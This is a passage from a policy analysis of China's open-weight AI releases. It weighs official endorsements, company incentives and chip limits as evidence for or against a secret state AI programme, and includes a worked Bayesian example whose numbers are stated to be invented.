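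The developer also gives up money. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang Wenfeng and investors, notes that DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs its models on the company's own machines. Many Chinese businesses and government offices connected DeepSeek to their internal systems after R1 came out.

China as a whole gives up less than it seems to by releasing its models. So far most of them have been weaker than those of the leading American laboratories, which can pick up techniques from a Chinese release but not much capability. USCC argues that China also benefits, because wide use of its models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Chinese video models do compete with the best in the world, and ByteDance and Kuaishou keep theirs closed. They have an ordinary commercial reason to do so, as video is one of the few kinds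 of AI that Chinese customers readily pay for.

The official endorsement has also lasted. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce was still using the phrase from the 2017 plan, this time to justify easy treatment for open releases. Officials who wanted a cover story for a programme starting in 2026 would not have needed to begin nine years early. But an old phrase is less informative than a new one, because drafters copy established wording out of habit.

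The state's failure to stop the releases is better evidence than anything it has written. Webster infers from it that officials found the risks acceptable. Laboratory leaders told Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference for Asia Society, that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Reuters reported talks about a similar step that same month. Graylin offers three explanations for the conflicting accounts: the laboratories did not yet know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed weights. The first is hard to believe of Alibaba or Z.ai, since Reuters named both as taking part in the talks. The October draft fits the last explanation best. Laboratory leaders might not tell a foreign visitor about state pressure, but their companies kept releasing open models.

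### Praise without much money

A government that badly wanted open models could pay for them. ChinaTalk's April 2026 article *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* says that the money to support open source never arrived. The state had spent hundreds of billions on chips and had only begun to fund laboratories. ChinaTalk did not expect the state to find the billions needed for continued open development.

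Fortune (2026) reports that by July the state's AI investment fund had bought into DeepSeek, alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Liang promised in at least one meeting with investors to keep developing open models. So some state money has gone to a developer committed to openness, but the fund may have invested only to own a share of China's best-known AI company. Liang also told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek "a cent" if it failed, though ChinaTalk advises against taking that literally.

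"Open source" has become a loose term of approval. A commentator in the *People's Daily* described China's whole path of modernisation as "open-source", and The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that Xinhua applied the slogan "open source and openness" to chip architecture in March 2026. Such broad use of the phrase does not commit the government to publishing any particular language model. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the Shanghai conference calls for an open-source ecosystem, but it also asks governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property, which a company could quote to defend keeping its best model closed.

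Praise for open models doesn't rule out a stronger model that nobody has announced. Tang Jie, the co-founder of Z.ai, one of China's best-known publishers of model weights, wrote in the *People's Daily* in May 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs", which together would help the ecosystem grow and protect national security. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes a "whole-of-nation" approach to foundation models as part of Beijing's strategy, so state-led work alongside the companies' releases would be consistent with Chinese policy.

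A shortage of chips limits how good such a hidden model could be. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories still train their frontier models largely on foreign chips, accessed through partners abroad. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's processors were about two generations behind. A secret programme would therefore have to use weaker chips at home or rent machines in other countries, where it would be harder to hide. It might produce a model about as good as those that Moonshot and DeepSeek publish, but it is much less likely to produce one far ahead of them.

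### The technology crackdown of 2020

Beijing has turned against an industry it had praised. In August 2019 the State Council's General Office issued guidance on helping internet platforms to develop, which told regulators to be tolerant and cautious with them. On 3 November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech ten days earlier. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

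In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert cites this crackdown as a warning and adds that "AI is not immune to this". Several founders lost their influence, and their companies lost a great deal of market value. Fortune (2026) writes that the AI boom rescued the big technology companies from "years of regulatory purgatory".

An endorsement from 2025 or 2026 is therefore a poor guide to policy in 2028. But the precedent is better evidence for a sudden halt to open releases than for a secret merger, because it shows that a government can crack down on its technology companies for years without taking over their research. The regulators acted in public and left Alibaba and Tencent as separate private companies. Part of the campaign was against monopoly, so it pushed the companies to compete harder.

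### The companies' own reasons

Openness was largely the companies' choice, and officials endorsed open models only after DeepSeek's success. Lambert thinks the companies wanted to win users quickly and catch up with American competitors. According to Stanford HAI, Baidu had pursued a closed strategy but then began to publish the weights of some of its flagship models. There is no known government order behind that change.

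Liang gave his reasons for publishing DeepSeek's models in a July 2024 interview, when probably few officials were paying attention to him. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* introduced a translation to English readers. He argued that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, because in a fast-changing technology a closed model gives only brief protection before others catch up, and a company's lasting advantage is what its team has learned. UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* quotes him calling it "an additional honour" to give work away and saying that a company gains "cultural appeal" by doing so. In the version on MR Online, he says openness "attracts talent".

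Talent matters to the state as well as to the companies. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) cites a former GitHub employee who sees open source as the way Chinese developers are trained, and as one reason China produces about half of the world's AI researchers. The authorities have left GitHub accessible while blocking most large Western sites.

The chip shortage gives companies another reason to publish their models' weights. A laboratory needs the same chips to answer users' questions and to train its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve some of those users on their own hardware. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan says that a company such as Moonshot can spread its influence this way even when it lacks the hardware to serve everyone. Chan thinks chip controls make openness more attractive to Chinese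 companies but do not fully explain it.

Graylin also found that the laboratories increasingly depend on demand from abroad, because text models and general assistants earn little inside China. Open weights help win over foreigners who would not send their data to China. Open models can still bring in revenue, because many customers would rather pay for hosted access than buy their own machines. According to the leaked minutes, Liang expected DeepSeek's revenue from businesses to reach hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026.

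The same companies keep models closed when that looks more profitable. AI Central dates Alibaba's move towards closed models to September 2025, when the company launched Qwen3-Max without weights. For months afterwards, Alibaba published smaller models and sold access to its strongest ones. Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed in the spring of 2026. Moonshot technicians told The Strategist in May that the research team favoured open models, while the marketing team wanted closed ones for their higher revenue.

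ChinaTalk's April article described these closures as the start of a lasting change, driven by Chinese laboratories' need for money. But by July, Z.ai and Moonshot had released large open models and Alibaba had promised to publish Qwen 3.8. Alibaba made its promise on 19 July, two days after Xi called for openness in Shanghai, and The Strategist says the speech was the likely reason. The speech may have been the reason, but Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 only three days earlier, and Alibaba would not have wanted to lose developers to it.

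The companies' own interests explain most of these decisions, which went back and forth within a year while the official line hardly changed. Moonshot wanted to publish K3, so the release shows only that officials tolerated it. If a ministry had ordered Moonshot to publish against its commercial interest, the release would have shown that the ministry wanted the model in foreign hands. The release is still evidence against a programme that takes over the companies' laboratories, since a government running one would have had to stop Moonshot, but it is very little evidence of what the state is doing in its own laboratories.

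### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, helps show the difference between words and releases. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a secret, centralised AI programme. Imagine 1,000 possible Chinas that fit what this person knows, of which 200 have such a programme and 800 do not.

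Suppose that 200 of 1,000 possible Chinas have a secret programme, and that officials would go on endorsing open source in 60 per cent of those with a programme and 90 per cent of those without. Officials would then continue in 120 Chinas with a programme and 720 without. Since officials have continued, the chance of a programme falls from 20 per cent to 120 out of 840, or about 14 per cent.

Now suppose companies would release their best models in 30 per cent of the remaining cases with a programme and 80 per cent of those without. That leaves 36 cases with a programme and 576 without, so the chance of a programme falls to 36 out of 612, or about 6 per cent.

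| Evidence so far | Cases with a programme | Cases without | Chance of a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Officials keep endorsing open source | 120 | 720 | About 14% |
| Companies also release their best models | 36 | 576 | About 6% |

The releases change the estimate more than endorsement does, because they are much less likely if there is a secret programme than if there isn't. Endorsement is roughly as likely in either case.

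All of these inputs are invented, because nobody has a record of secret AI programmes that would show how often governments running them also praise open source. Someone who started at 50 per cent would finish at 20 per cent on the same evidence. The result also depends on what "programme" means. A classified project that left the companies alone would hardly affect their releases, so the probability of releases with such a project might be 70 per cent instead of 30. The second step would then lower the estimate only from about 14 per cent to about 13 per cent.

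The second step also assumes that the two signs are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether a programme existed, knowing about the endorsement would not change the likelihood of a release. This is doubtful, since companies may publish partly because officials have told them it is welcome. A government that praised openness to hide a secret programme would also want the releases to continue, because its praise would look insincere without them.

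In the extreme case, companies would release their best models only where officials endorsed open source. Suppose that releases still happen in 60 of the 200 imagined Chinas with a programme (30 per cent) and 640 of the 800 without one (80 per cent). Officials endorsed open source in all 700 of these cases, so once we know about the releases, the endorsement doesn't change the estimate. The chance of a programme is 60 out of 700, or about 9 per cent. Treating the endorsement and the releases as independent would have counted part of the same evidence twice.

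Repeated official texts create the same problem on a larger scale. If someone treated five documents with the same line on open source as five independent signs, they would lower their estimate from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, even if no model had been released. The drafters took much of the wording from one another, so the five documents should count for little more than one.

### Forecasts of how long openness will last

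The Strategist reports that Matt Sheehan expects openness to continue because he thinks it brings the Communist Party too many political advantages to give up. Loke also sees openness as a long-term commitment, and thinks officials will use risk tiers and testing before release instead of a blanket ban. But Loke calls it "almost beside the point" whether future Chinese AI has open weights, since China could also share know-how and infrastructure. A government could keep that broader commitment to sharing while withholding its best models.

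Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disagrees about China's most powerful models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026), he judged that they were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Two weeks later, the export draft offered new open models an automatic licence. This does not fit an early closure, though it does give officials a way to impose one.

Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that as the hacking and biological risks of open models approach those of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that such models are too dangerous to release. If so, China could close its frontier models without a central programme, since the American restrictions on Mythos did not require Anthropic to merge with OpenAI.

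Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) takes a position between these views. It finds several separate reasons for openness, including cheap training, prestige and the wish to undercut American companies' prices, and argues that the policy is more durable because it does not depend on any one of them. It also identifies thresholds at which openness could end. One is consolidation within China, presumably because a few surviving companies would have less need to give models away for attention. Graylin saw this happening at the 2026 exhibition in Shanghai, which featured far fewer models than the more than 100 shown the year before. Graylin suspects the agreement on open weights is less secure than the laboratories believe.

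In other forecasts, open and closed work continue together. The Strategist expects China to go on sharing many of the things people need to build AI, but to be less willing to publish a frontier model of unprecedented power. In an August 2026 commentary in Fortune, Graylin and Shao assume that both China and the United States will keep their own national security programmes, and argue that the two countries could still treat civilian AI as a global public good. On this view, a country can release open models and do secret state work at the same time, so a long run of releases would not make the secret work less likely.

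Lambert also suggests that China's output of open models could stay the same even if the way it produced them changed greatly, which would make the change hard to detect from outside. Officials could have more say over what the laboratories work on and who sees the results first, while foreigners kept downloading a new model every few months.
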